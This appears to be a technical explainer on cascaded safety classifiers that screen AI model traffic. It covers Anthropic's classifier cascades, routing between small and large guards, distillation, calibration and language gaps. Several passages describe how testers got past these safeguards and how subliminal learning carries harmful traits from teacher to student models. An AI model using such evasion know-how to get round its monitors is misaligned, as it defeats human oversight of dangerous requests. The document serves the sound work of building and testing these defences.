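The cascade catches about 86 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and about one flag in four is correct. If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, it would have caught 95 but turned away nearly 55,000 harmless exchanges, so only about one flag in 580 would have been correct. The second stage wrongly clears nine or ten harmful exchanges but removes 99.5% of the false positives. Its 0.5% error rate is hard to achieve because the harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones that look most suspicious.

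Suppose the large guard needs 100 units of computing per exchange, while the small guard needs 1 and escalates 5.5% of exchanges. The cascade then uses an average of 1 + 0.055 × 100 = 6.5 units per exchange, compared with 100 for running the large guard on everything. If the small guard needed 33 units, the average would be 38.5, most of it used by the small guard. A cascade saves a lot of computing only if its first stage uses very little and escalates few exchanges.

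### Why rare harms are difficult

The one-in-four figure depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are. If 1,000 in a million exchanges were harmful, about three in four of the two guards' flags would be correct. If 10 in a million were harmful, the guards would catch about 9 and still flag about 275 harmless exchanges, so roughly one flag in 33 would be correct.

When harms are rare, better recall does little to make flags more trustworthy. In the original example, a second stage that caught every harmful exchange it received would raise the share of correct flags from 24% to 26%. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise it to 38%. An operator who wants trustworthy flags should therefore work mainly on reducing false positives, and should be slow to punish a user over a single flag.

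Rarity also makes the first stage's misses hard to find. In the example, 5 harmful exchanges are among the 945,000 that the first stage passed. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding one. Operators therefore usually estimate R₁ from attacks that testers have written, and the estimate is good only if real attacks resemble the testers' attacks.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

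Anthropic's system is the best-documented cascade of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues built it to stop AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its synthetic training data is based on a written set of rules, called a constitution.

The team began with separate input and output filters. Testers got past them with attacks in which neither the request nor the reply looked harmful by itself. These attacks also made the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference worries the team because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the assistant less.

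Cunningham and colleagues then replaced both filters with one exchange classifier, which checks the growing reply together with the conversation. For this they reused the existing input filter, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from its small Claude Haiku 3.5 model, without any new training. This took 50% more compute, because the old output filter had been a smaller model.

To reduce computing, the team built a two-stage cascade. They fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a model about a third of that size for the first. They set the first stage's threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second. That works out to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computing needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. The exchange classifier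 needed 5.4 times as much computing as the whole system, but a newer model and more efficient software account for about a threefold saving, so the cascade itself roughly halved the computing.

The final version replaces the small text guard with a linear probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
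|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The saving in computing is large, but the refusal rates are harder to interpret. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system, but the team's rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million exchanges, and the paper does not report how many of them were correct.

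For the attack tests, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

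The four systems had 13, 2, 5 and 1 findings, which are too few to rank the last three. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, with nearly an even chance of one or none. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger, because the three systems that use them had 8 findings in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older filters.

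Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The four systems protected different versions of Claude. Experts working outside the reward programme did find attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across the questions, though finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

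The team also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked properly. A cascade adds a routing step where such bugs can occur, so it needs testing as a whole.

### Combining the probe's score with the classifier's

In a plain cascade, the first stage has no further influence once it has escalated a case. Anthropic's final system uses the probe's score again in the decision:

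final score = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Here z is each guard's raw score, before the logistic function. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a raw score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2. The classifier's score alone corresponds to about a 12% chance of harm. The combined score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, which corresponds to about 79%.

Averaging helps most when the two guards make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, an equally weighted average has (1 + ρ)/2 times the error variance of either guard alone. If the correlation were 0.9, averaging would remove only 5% of the variance, but if it were 0.4, averaging would remove 30%.

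The probe and the text classifiers learned from nearly the same examples, so the training data can't explain much of the low correlation that Cunningham and colleagues found between them. A more likely explanation is that the probe reads the assistant's own activations. An attack fails if the assistant can't understand the disguised request, so the activations may contain signs of a meaning that the text classifier's smaller network missed.

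When the two guards in a plain cascade make different mistakes, there are fewer false positives because both guards rarely flag the same harmless exchange. However, a harmful exchange gets through if either guard misses it. Averaging the scores catches some of these misses, because a confident score from the probe can outweigh an uncertain one from the classifier, but it can't catch an exchange that the probe never escalated.

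On a fixed collection of attacks, the combination was more robust than the text classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. The saving is smaller in production, where escalating 5.5% of traffic means the classifier runs about 18 times less often than if it checked everything. The team chose the best weights for its comparison using the same attacks it tested on, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well.

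Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini saves more compute by also using the probe to decide obvious attacks, but the probe can then refuse a request without a second check.

### Anthropic's later deployments

Anthropic has since used the same design against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released publicly in June 2026, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a separate language model that judges what the probe escalates. The outcome again depends on both scores. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers mainly on long agent tasks, since these make large-scale abuse possible, and repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated testers.

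In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they set up a similar fallback. With a fallback, a false positive usually means a weaker answer instead of none, so the operator can also set the final stage to flag more requests. Anthropic acknowledges that it put broad coverage first to launch sooner and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards.

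The safeguards made attacks much harder but not impossible. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single questions. About two days later, it had extended the attack to some tasks with several steps, though it could not reliably complete long ones. In a separate test of browser exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after 27 turns on average. A guard may need to see a good deal of an agent's work before the purpose becomes clear.

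Anthropic both tightened and loosened Fable 5's safeguards over the summer. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls, but this figure covers only that one known technique. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work that could serve both research and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped requests Anthropic was willing to allow.

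Anthropic reports in the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, that it kept its real-time classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and the wider restrictions on biology research it introduced with Fable 5.

### Predicting when the larger guard will do better

Anthropic's cascade escalates exchanges that look harmful. Another approach is to escalate those the small guard is likely to get wrong, including ones it would confidently pass. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried this with the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3.

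They first calculated how well a perfect router could perform. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.709. A perfect router would know the right answers and use the large guard's verdict only where the large guard was right and the small one was wrong. It would reach an F1 of 0.815 while using the large guard's verdict for 5.3% of the cases. It would beat the large guard because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

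A router in real use has no access to the correct answers, so the team trained one to predict when the small guard would be wrong and the large one right. They ran both guards on labelled examples and marked those cases 1 and all others 0. Few examples were marked 1, so they used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each example and labelled those in the same way. The router is a small network that reads the small guard's last layer, much as a probe reads an assistant's activations. It needs very little extra computation because the small guard has already computed that layer.

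The obvious alternative is to escalate whenever the small guard is unsure. Lee and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

where q is the small guard's probability that the case is harmful. Entropy is 1 when q is 0.5 and falls to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. The team escalated cases with an entropy above 0.5, which means a q between about 0.11 and 0.89.

The table shows F1 averaged over six test sets. Routing F1 measures how well each method picked out the cases that only the large guard got right. The last column shows the time needed to check the 5,083 prompts in ToxicChat.

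| Method | Routing F1 | F1 of final verdicts | Time on ToxicChat (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | – | 0.672 | 33 |
| Escalate when the small guard is unsure | 0.346 | 0.739 | 94 |
| SafeRoute | 0.505 | 0.755 | 75 |
| Large guard alone | – | 0.750 | 149 |

SafeRoute did about as well as the large guard while sending it 19.7% of cases. It was also better and faster than routing by the small guard's confidence, although that simpler method achieved most of the improvement in the final verdicts. An operator who can't train a router would still gain a lot from confidence-based routing.

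The small guard's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases to pass to the large guard. The small guard can be confident but wrong, and then the case is not passed on. It can also be unsure about a case that it would have gotten right anyway, or that the large guard would get wrong too, and passing on such a case doesn't improve the result. Adjusting the small guard's probabilities to match its actual accuracy did not fix this. The standard adjustment lowered routing F1 to 0.259 because it made the small guard less confident, which sent many more cases to the large one.

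Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a router's mistakes can matter:

loss with the router ≤ loss with perfect routing + M · √p

Here p is the probability that the router picks the wrong guard, and M measures how far apart the two guards' losses typically are. If the guards nearly always perform alike, M is small and poor routing does little damage. Because the bound scales with the square root of p, halving it requires cutting the router's error rate to a quarter.

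The router still fell far short of perfect routing, which would have given an average F1 of 0.824. SafeRoute gets no direct information about the large guard, and when the team gave it data from the large guard's layers as well, the system became slower than running the large guard on everything. It also depends on training examples that resemble the difficult cases it will meet. With an 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian as the large guard, SafeRoute again chose between the guards more accurately than confidence-based routing did, but its final verdicts were slightly worse on two of the six test sets.

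These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, a formatting error made the small guard classify the wrong part of about 70% of the training examples. The main conclusions held after the correction, but the error shows how easily a cascade can go wrong in the software that connects its models.

### Filtering by topic at OpenAI

The first stage can also check only whether a text is about a given subject, which is easier than judging whether it is harmful. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm with small, fast classifiers that have high recall. Safety Reasoner, the internal counterpart of gpt-oss-safeguard, then compares the content they flag with a detailed policy and determines how the system should respond.

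A small model can recognise that a conversation is about biology without telling a student's question from a dangerous one. This makes high recall easier, and OpenAI can change the detailed policy without retraining the small classifier. But every ordinary biology question then goes to the larger model, which may help explain why safety reasoning has taken up so much of OpenAI's computing in some launches. Anthropic's probe has to recognise misuse, which is harder, but it escalates fewer conversations. A topic filter would miss an attack that hides its subject, and the probe could miss one that hides its purpose.

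If OpenAI trained these small classifiers on hand-labelled examples, as it did its other conventional classifiers, they are not distilled, even though they do the same job as a distilled guard.

OpenAI also varies how much computing power it uses over time. It often launches a new model with a strict policy and uses a lot of computing power to apply it carefully, then adjusts the policy as it learns how people use the model.

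### A commercial example: DoorDash

Cascades are also useful for less dramatic harms. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the delivery company DoorDash checks millions of messages a day between couriers and customers for abuse.

DoorDash started with three third-party models. A free moderation service checked every message, with a threshold so low that it flagged about 10% of them. A fast language model cleared most of those, leaving about 0.2% of all messages for a slower, more precise model. That model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored at least 4 in two of these categories, the courier could cancel the order.

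After several months, the company had about 10 million data points from this system and used them to train its own small model. The new model replaced the first two stages and handles 99.8% of messages by itself. It usually responds in under 300 milliseconds, while messages passed to the precise model can take up to three seconds. If 0.2% of messages wait an extra three seconds, the average delay rises by 6 milliseconds.

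The training labels were probably the earlier models' verdicts, which would make the new model a distilled guard. The free service, the first stage of the cascade, cleared 90% of messages without further checks. Any abuse it regularly missed would then be labeled safe in the training data, and the new model could learn to miss it too. DoorDash could check for this by sending a random sample of cleared messages to the precise model.

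Pereira reports that incidents of low and medium severity have fallen by 50% since the launch. This is a better measure of success than a test score, but the drop covers all of SafeChat, including its checks on images and calls and the option to cancel an order. Other changes may also have contributed, since the comparison is between periods before and after the launch, not between similar groups with and without the system. Pereira gives no figure for how much abuse the small model misses.

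For severe or repeated abuse, DoorDash adds human reviewers, who can suspend or remove an account. Human review is the most expensive stage of this cascade, and reviewers have time to look closely because the models have already cleared nearly everything else.

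## What a small guard fails to learn from its teacher

A cascade can't catch a harmful message once its small guard has let it through, so operators need to know which messages the guard is likely to miss. They can't tell this from the guard's accuracy. In the made-up example below, a teacher and two of its students judge the same 1,000 messages.

| Type of message | Number | Teacher's mistakes | Student A's mistakes | Student B's mistakes |
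|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 500 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Common harms | 400 | 24 | 40 | 10 |
| Rare harms | 100 | 6 | 10 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Both students are 90% accurate, but of the 100 messages with rare harms, student A misses 10 and student B misses 70, so they must disagree on at least 60 of them.

Fidelity compares a student with its teacher instead of with the correct answers:

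fidelity = messages on which student and teacher agree / all messages

Student A's fidelity is 96% if it repeats all 60 of the teacher's mistakes and adds 40 of its own, but 84% if none of its 100 mistakes overlap with the teacher's. The average can be misleading here too, since student B's fidelity could be as high as 91% overall but can't be higher than 36% on the rare harms.

Fidelity is more practical to measure than accuracy because nobody has to label the messages. A developer can run both models on a sample of real traffic and read the cases where they disagree.

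### Agreement depends on the training examples

Training reduces the loss only on the training examples. Many students can fit those examples equally well and still give different verdicts on other messages, and the loss does not favour those that agree with the teacher on these other messages.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely students match their teachers. On handwritten digits, a student that trained on several hundred thousand extra images agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best student agreed with its teacher, a group of five networks, on only 86%. Even this figure overstates how much the student learned from that teacher, because students that had copied a different teacher often agreed with the first one nearly as well. They did so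 because all of these models were usually right.

Extra training data helped only a little, because the students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images. In one experiment the student had the same structure as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, but the training algorithm did not find it from a random start. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after ordinary training and on 83% after training for almost 17 times as long. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the team set the student's starting parameters three eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's.

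These percentages don't apply directly to guards, since two models agree more easily when there are only two possible answers. But Stanton and colleagues also found that student models didn't fully match their teachers when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which is closer to a guard's task.

Earlier work found that the students with the highest fidelity, meaning those that agreed most with their teachers, were not always the most accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises this conclusion. With small training sets, the students that gained most from distillation also had the highest fidelity, although agreement never reached 100%. Fidelity may therefore matter most for rare harms, where guard developers have few examples.

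### A test of ten guards on unseen prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared how ten guards performed on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 unseen prompts written for the study. The table shows the percentage of prompts that nine of the guards judged correctly. It omits the tenth, a community version of Llama Guard, because the paper doesn't give separate scores for the two sets.

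| Guard | Public prompts | Unseen prompts | All harmful prompts | All harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8 billion) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 44.8% | 89.8% |
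| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but also the largest drop on the unseen ones, 57.2 percentage points. The two sets are not directly comparable, because 135 of the 145 unseen prompts were harmful, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because the published totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful unseen ones.

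The different mix does affect the ranking. Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smaller Llama Guard 3 had the smallest drops, and Young suggests they may be better choices against new attacks. But they also wrongly flagged more than a third of harmless prompts. A guard that flags many prompts, harmful or not, will do relatively well on a set where 93% of the prompts are harmful.

Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in style and may have been harder, since Young wrote them to get past guards. With 145 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is too large to rank guards with similar scores, but much smaller than Qwen3Guard's drop.

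The guards Nemotron and Granite Guardian 3.2 also responded to harmful prompts by writing the requested content instead of a verdict, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses respectively. Young attributes this to their original training as general assistants. A student that can only output a score can't make this mistake.

Training on more varied examples is the most direct way to improve a guard's results on unfamiliar prompts, and HarmAug tries to supply such examples. The developer also needs a private test set, with new prompts added regularly, because a public one may end up in the training data.

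### Rare and subtle cases

A small model has fewer parameters for storing distinctions than its teacher. If it can't learn all of them, it tends to learn the ones that matter in common cases, because getting those cases right reduces the average loss most. A student that misjudged every example of a harm that made up 1% of the data would lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied this effect in image classifiers. They removed different shares of the parameters and trained 30 models at each level to separate real changes from chance. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 of the categories changed significantly more or less than this overall decline would predict, and the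 losses were much larger than the gains.

The team then looked at the images on which the pruned and unpruned models usually gave different answers. Even the unpruned models got only about 40% of these images right, compared with 77% of all images. Human reviewers judged that 44% of them required telling very similar things apart, such as two species of crab, compared with 9% of other images. A guard faces the same difficulty when a nurse and a poisoner ask almost the same question about a drug. The reviewers also found that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the pruned models' apparent mistakes were reasonable answers.

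Hooker and colleagues studied pruning and quantization. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, asked the same question about distillation. They trained each student with and without a teacher to separate the effect of distillation from that of size. In one ImageNet experiment at a low temperature, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 68.6% to 68.9% and significantly changed its accuracy on 77 of the 1,000 categories, though about 50 would pass the significance test by chance. The distilled student differed from its teacher in 314 categories, so most of that difference probably came from using a smaller network.

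A better teacher doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) distilled language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first but eventually got worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The better the teacher was, the harder it was for the student to match its predictions. The gap depended on how well each model could learn, which is only partly a matter of size.

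The same study found that ordinary training catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and compute. Distillation was more efficient when the student's training budget was limited and the teacher already existed or had other uses, as is usual for a guard. The students in the study were learning to predict the next word, which is much harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so the capacity gap may be smaller for guards. A developer should still try more than one teacher before assuming that the strongest is best.

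It is hard to tell whether a particular guard has reached the limit of its capacity. Oblakov and colleagues changed the training data of HiveTraceGuard-Pro six times and its training objective once to improve its verdicts on text with altered spelling. The versions that caught more harmful requests also tended to flag more harmless ones. This could mean that the model's 0.6 billion parameters are too few, or that the training examples were still inadequate. Training a larger version would have helped to settle the question, but the team did not do so.

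The developer should measure recall separately for each category of harm. If recall stays low for a category even after training the student on many more examples of it, the operator can send all inputs on that topic to a larger guard.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A teacher's random mistakes do little damage. If it wrongly passes one in twenty requests for forged documents, the student sees nineteen correct labels for every wrong one and can still learn the rule. But if the teacher passes every such request that uses slang, the student learns to pass them too.

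Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that a student took on more of its teacher's pattern of strengths and weaknesses when they raised the temperature from 2 to 5, which gives the student more information about the teacher's less likely answers. The number of categories in which the student differed significantly from its teacher fell from 314 to 218, while the number in which it differed from the same network trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 190. The student's overall accuracy also rose by about a point, so the copying helped on average.

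When the teacher is the only source of labels, as it was for HarmAug's added examples, both parts of the loss push the student towards the teacher's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

The best remedy is to have people check the labels where the teacher and an unrelated model disagree. This finds more mistakes per hour than checking random labels, though it misses mistakes the two models share.

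### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Harmful behaviour spread in the same way from a teacher trained to misbehave, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

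*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

The main condition for a trait to pass from teacher to student is that both start from the same base model. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models start with the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The theorem doesn't cover how much of a trait will show up in the student's behaviour.

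The effect also seems fragile, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions before the conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen model gave wolves as its answer 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but only 13% when the team removed the instructions used in training. OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so the team could not examine it, and their explanation may not cover the GPT results.

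None of these experiments tested a guard, and many distilled guards don't meet the main condition, which is that the teacher and student share starting parameters. HarmAug's student, for example, is a DeBERTa model and its teacher is a Llama model. Even two sizes of the same model family don't normally share starting parameters. A yes-or-no verdict also carries far less information than a list of numbers, which leaves less room for hidden signals.

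The risk is more plausible if a guard shares its teacher's base model and learns from explanations the teacher writes. Cloud and colleagues found that removing suspicious examples was not enough to prevent the effect. Choosing a student with a different base model is a more reliable precaution.

### Unreliable confidence

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the verdicts into bands by confidence and compute

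ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in band b and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 60 of 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

Distillation can make a student overconfident, because training on hard labels pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Soft labels have much the same effect if the teacher is overconfident. But a good teacher can help. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, the student that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated.

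Large guards are often overconfident too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best had an average ECE of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. The same guard's calibration could vary widely between test sets. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from one assistant and 39.4% on replies from another.

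Newer results are mixed. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that four dedicated guards were better calibrated than six general language models, but several of the guards missed more harmful content of kinds that their documentation doesn't cover. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard is among the most accurate guards but has a relatively high expected calibration error (ECE) and makes more of its mistakes with over 90% confidence.

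The usual correction is temperature scaling, which applies a temperature T, as in distillation, to the finished guard's raw score z:

adjusted probability = σ(z / T)

Dividing a raw score of 3 by a temperature of 2 lowers the resulting probability from 95% to 82%. In Hu's test, fitting one temperature per model reduced the general models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), the same correction lowered a verdict-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

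Temperature scaling doesn't make a guard catch more harm, because it keeps the scores in the same order and moves none of them across 0.5. It mainly helps a cascade that uses confidence to decide which cases to escalate. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a guard is good. Of the five models Hu ranked, the one with the lowest ECE missed 54% of the harmful items.

Rescaling does little when nearly all the scores are one of two values. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were 0 or 1. That left almost no room to adjust the threshold, and at a false positive rate of 1% the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

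Even a well-calibrated guard can have the wrong threshold for new traffic, because some kinds of harmless messages score higher than others. At one fixed threshold, HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless Russian requests but 26.2% of harmless ones with one kind of altered spelling. Its false positive rate on replies also varied widely between collections.

A new threshold doesn't always help. When Oblakov and colleagues chose the best threshold for each of their three development sets, macro-F1 rose by no more than 0.003. The guard had an AUROC of 0.985 on a Russian set and 0.888 on an English one, so it was worse at ranking the English cases, which changing the threshold can't fix.

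An operator should set the threshold and temperature on a recent labelled sample of the traffic the guard will screen, and check both again when the product or its users change. Without a labelled sample, the operator can try contextual calibration, which measures the guard's bias on an input with no content and corrects for it. Liu and colleagues found this worked well for prompts, but temperature scaling worked better for replies.

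### Unfamiliar languages and formats

A guard trained on few Russian examples has had little chance to learn how Russian speakers phrase a threat or a joke. Its base model may also be weaker in Russian than in English, especially if it is small.

In the tests by Oblakov and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard nearly matched the largest in English but scored well below it on Russian requests. The F1 scores exaggerate the difference between the languages, because F1 drops when harmless cases greatly outnumber harmful ones, and only 345 of the 4,579 Russian requests were harmful, compared with about half of the English prompts. The small guard's weakness in Russian is still serious. It missed 14% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones, about twice the largest guard's rates of 8% and 3%.

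Other guards don't always do worse outside English. *TRACE*, a benchmark from August 2026, tested 18 guards in English and Chinese, and 17 of them had a higher F1 on the Chinese prompts. *TRACE* sampled the two languages separately, so the Chinese prompts may have been easier.

Oblakov and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same 4,417 attacks in English and Russian. The smallest Qwen3Guard caught 73% of them in English and 89% in Russian, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 71% in English and 60% in Russian. Qwen3Guard may have caught more in Russian partly because it flags more Russian text in general, but this set can't test that because it contained no harmless prompts. An operator needs to check for both missed attacks and false alarms in every language the product supports.

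Guards also have trouble with unfamiliar formats. *TRACE* also tests them on an assistant's written reasoning, which most guards have not been trained to judge. The benchmark uses 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and reply, drawn from four reasoning models' answers to 1,993 prompts. The 18 guards' average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on replies and 66% on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86% on prompts to 60% on reasoning. Probes trained on short prompts had similar trouble with very long ones.

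Suitable training examples can greatly improve a guard without making it larger. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests with one kind of altered spelling, because its training examples changed some letters differently from the test. After the team matched the letter changes to the test and rebalanced the training data, the final version missed 12.5%. Some of that improvement came from making the training data more like the test, so the guard could still miss requests altered in a different way.

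### Whether size or distillation was to blame

*TRACE* includes five families of guards in more than one size. The table gives the F1 of the smallest and largest guard in each.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Reasoning | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 and 8 | 48.4% and 73.1% | 52.9% and 63.1% | 51.0% and 66.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 | 49.4% and 60.5% | 53.9% and 59.0% | 50.4% and 57.9% |
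| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 | 85.5% and 88.4% | 71.8% and 75.7% | 81.5% and 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 and 8 | 83.5% and 91.2% | 65.9% and 82.6% | 68.7% and 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 | 88.2% and 88.3% | 76.6% and 84.3% | 81.7% and 86.1% |

The smallest guard did worse than the largest in every family and at every stage, though the two YuFeng-XGuard models were nearly equal on prompts. In the last three families, the gap was larger on reasoning than on prompts. A small guard that performs about as well as a large one on ordinary prompts may therefore be much weaker on harder material.

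Differences between families were often larger. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored about 19 to 21 points higher than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 at all three stages. Three language models voted on the labels, and one of them was a Qwen model, which could explain some of this lead. But the small Qwen3Guard also beat Llama Guard 4 on both English prompts and English replies in Oblakov and colleagues' tests, which used different labels.

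Young reached the opposite conclusion about size, because the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones. The Llama Guard result mostly reflects how often each version flags a prompt. The smaller one caught 36 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but also wrongly flagged 33 points more of the harmless ones. The smaller ShieldGemma was 8 points more accurate than the larger one, but its accuracy varied by 21 points depending on the wording of its instructions. In *TRACE*, the larger version did better in both families, so there is little reason to think being small helps.

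Neither test included the same guard trained with and without distillation, so neither can measure the effect of distillation directly. Guards without a known teacher also did badly on Young's unseen prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3, which learned from human annotations and synthetic examples, fell by 38 points. In *TRACE*, the smallest Qwen3Guard, which is distilled, scored more than twice as high in F1 on prompts as the first Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on experts' labels. In Guo and colleagues' matched comparison with ADRAG, however, the distilled guard did better than one of the same size trained directly.

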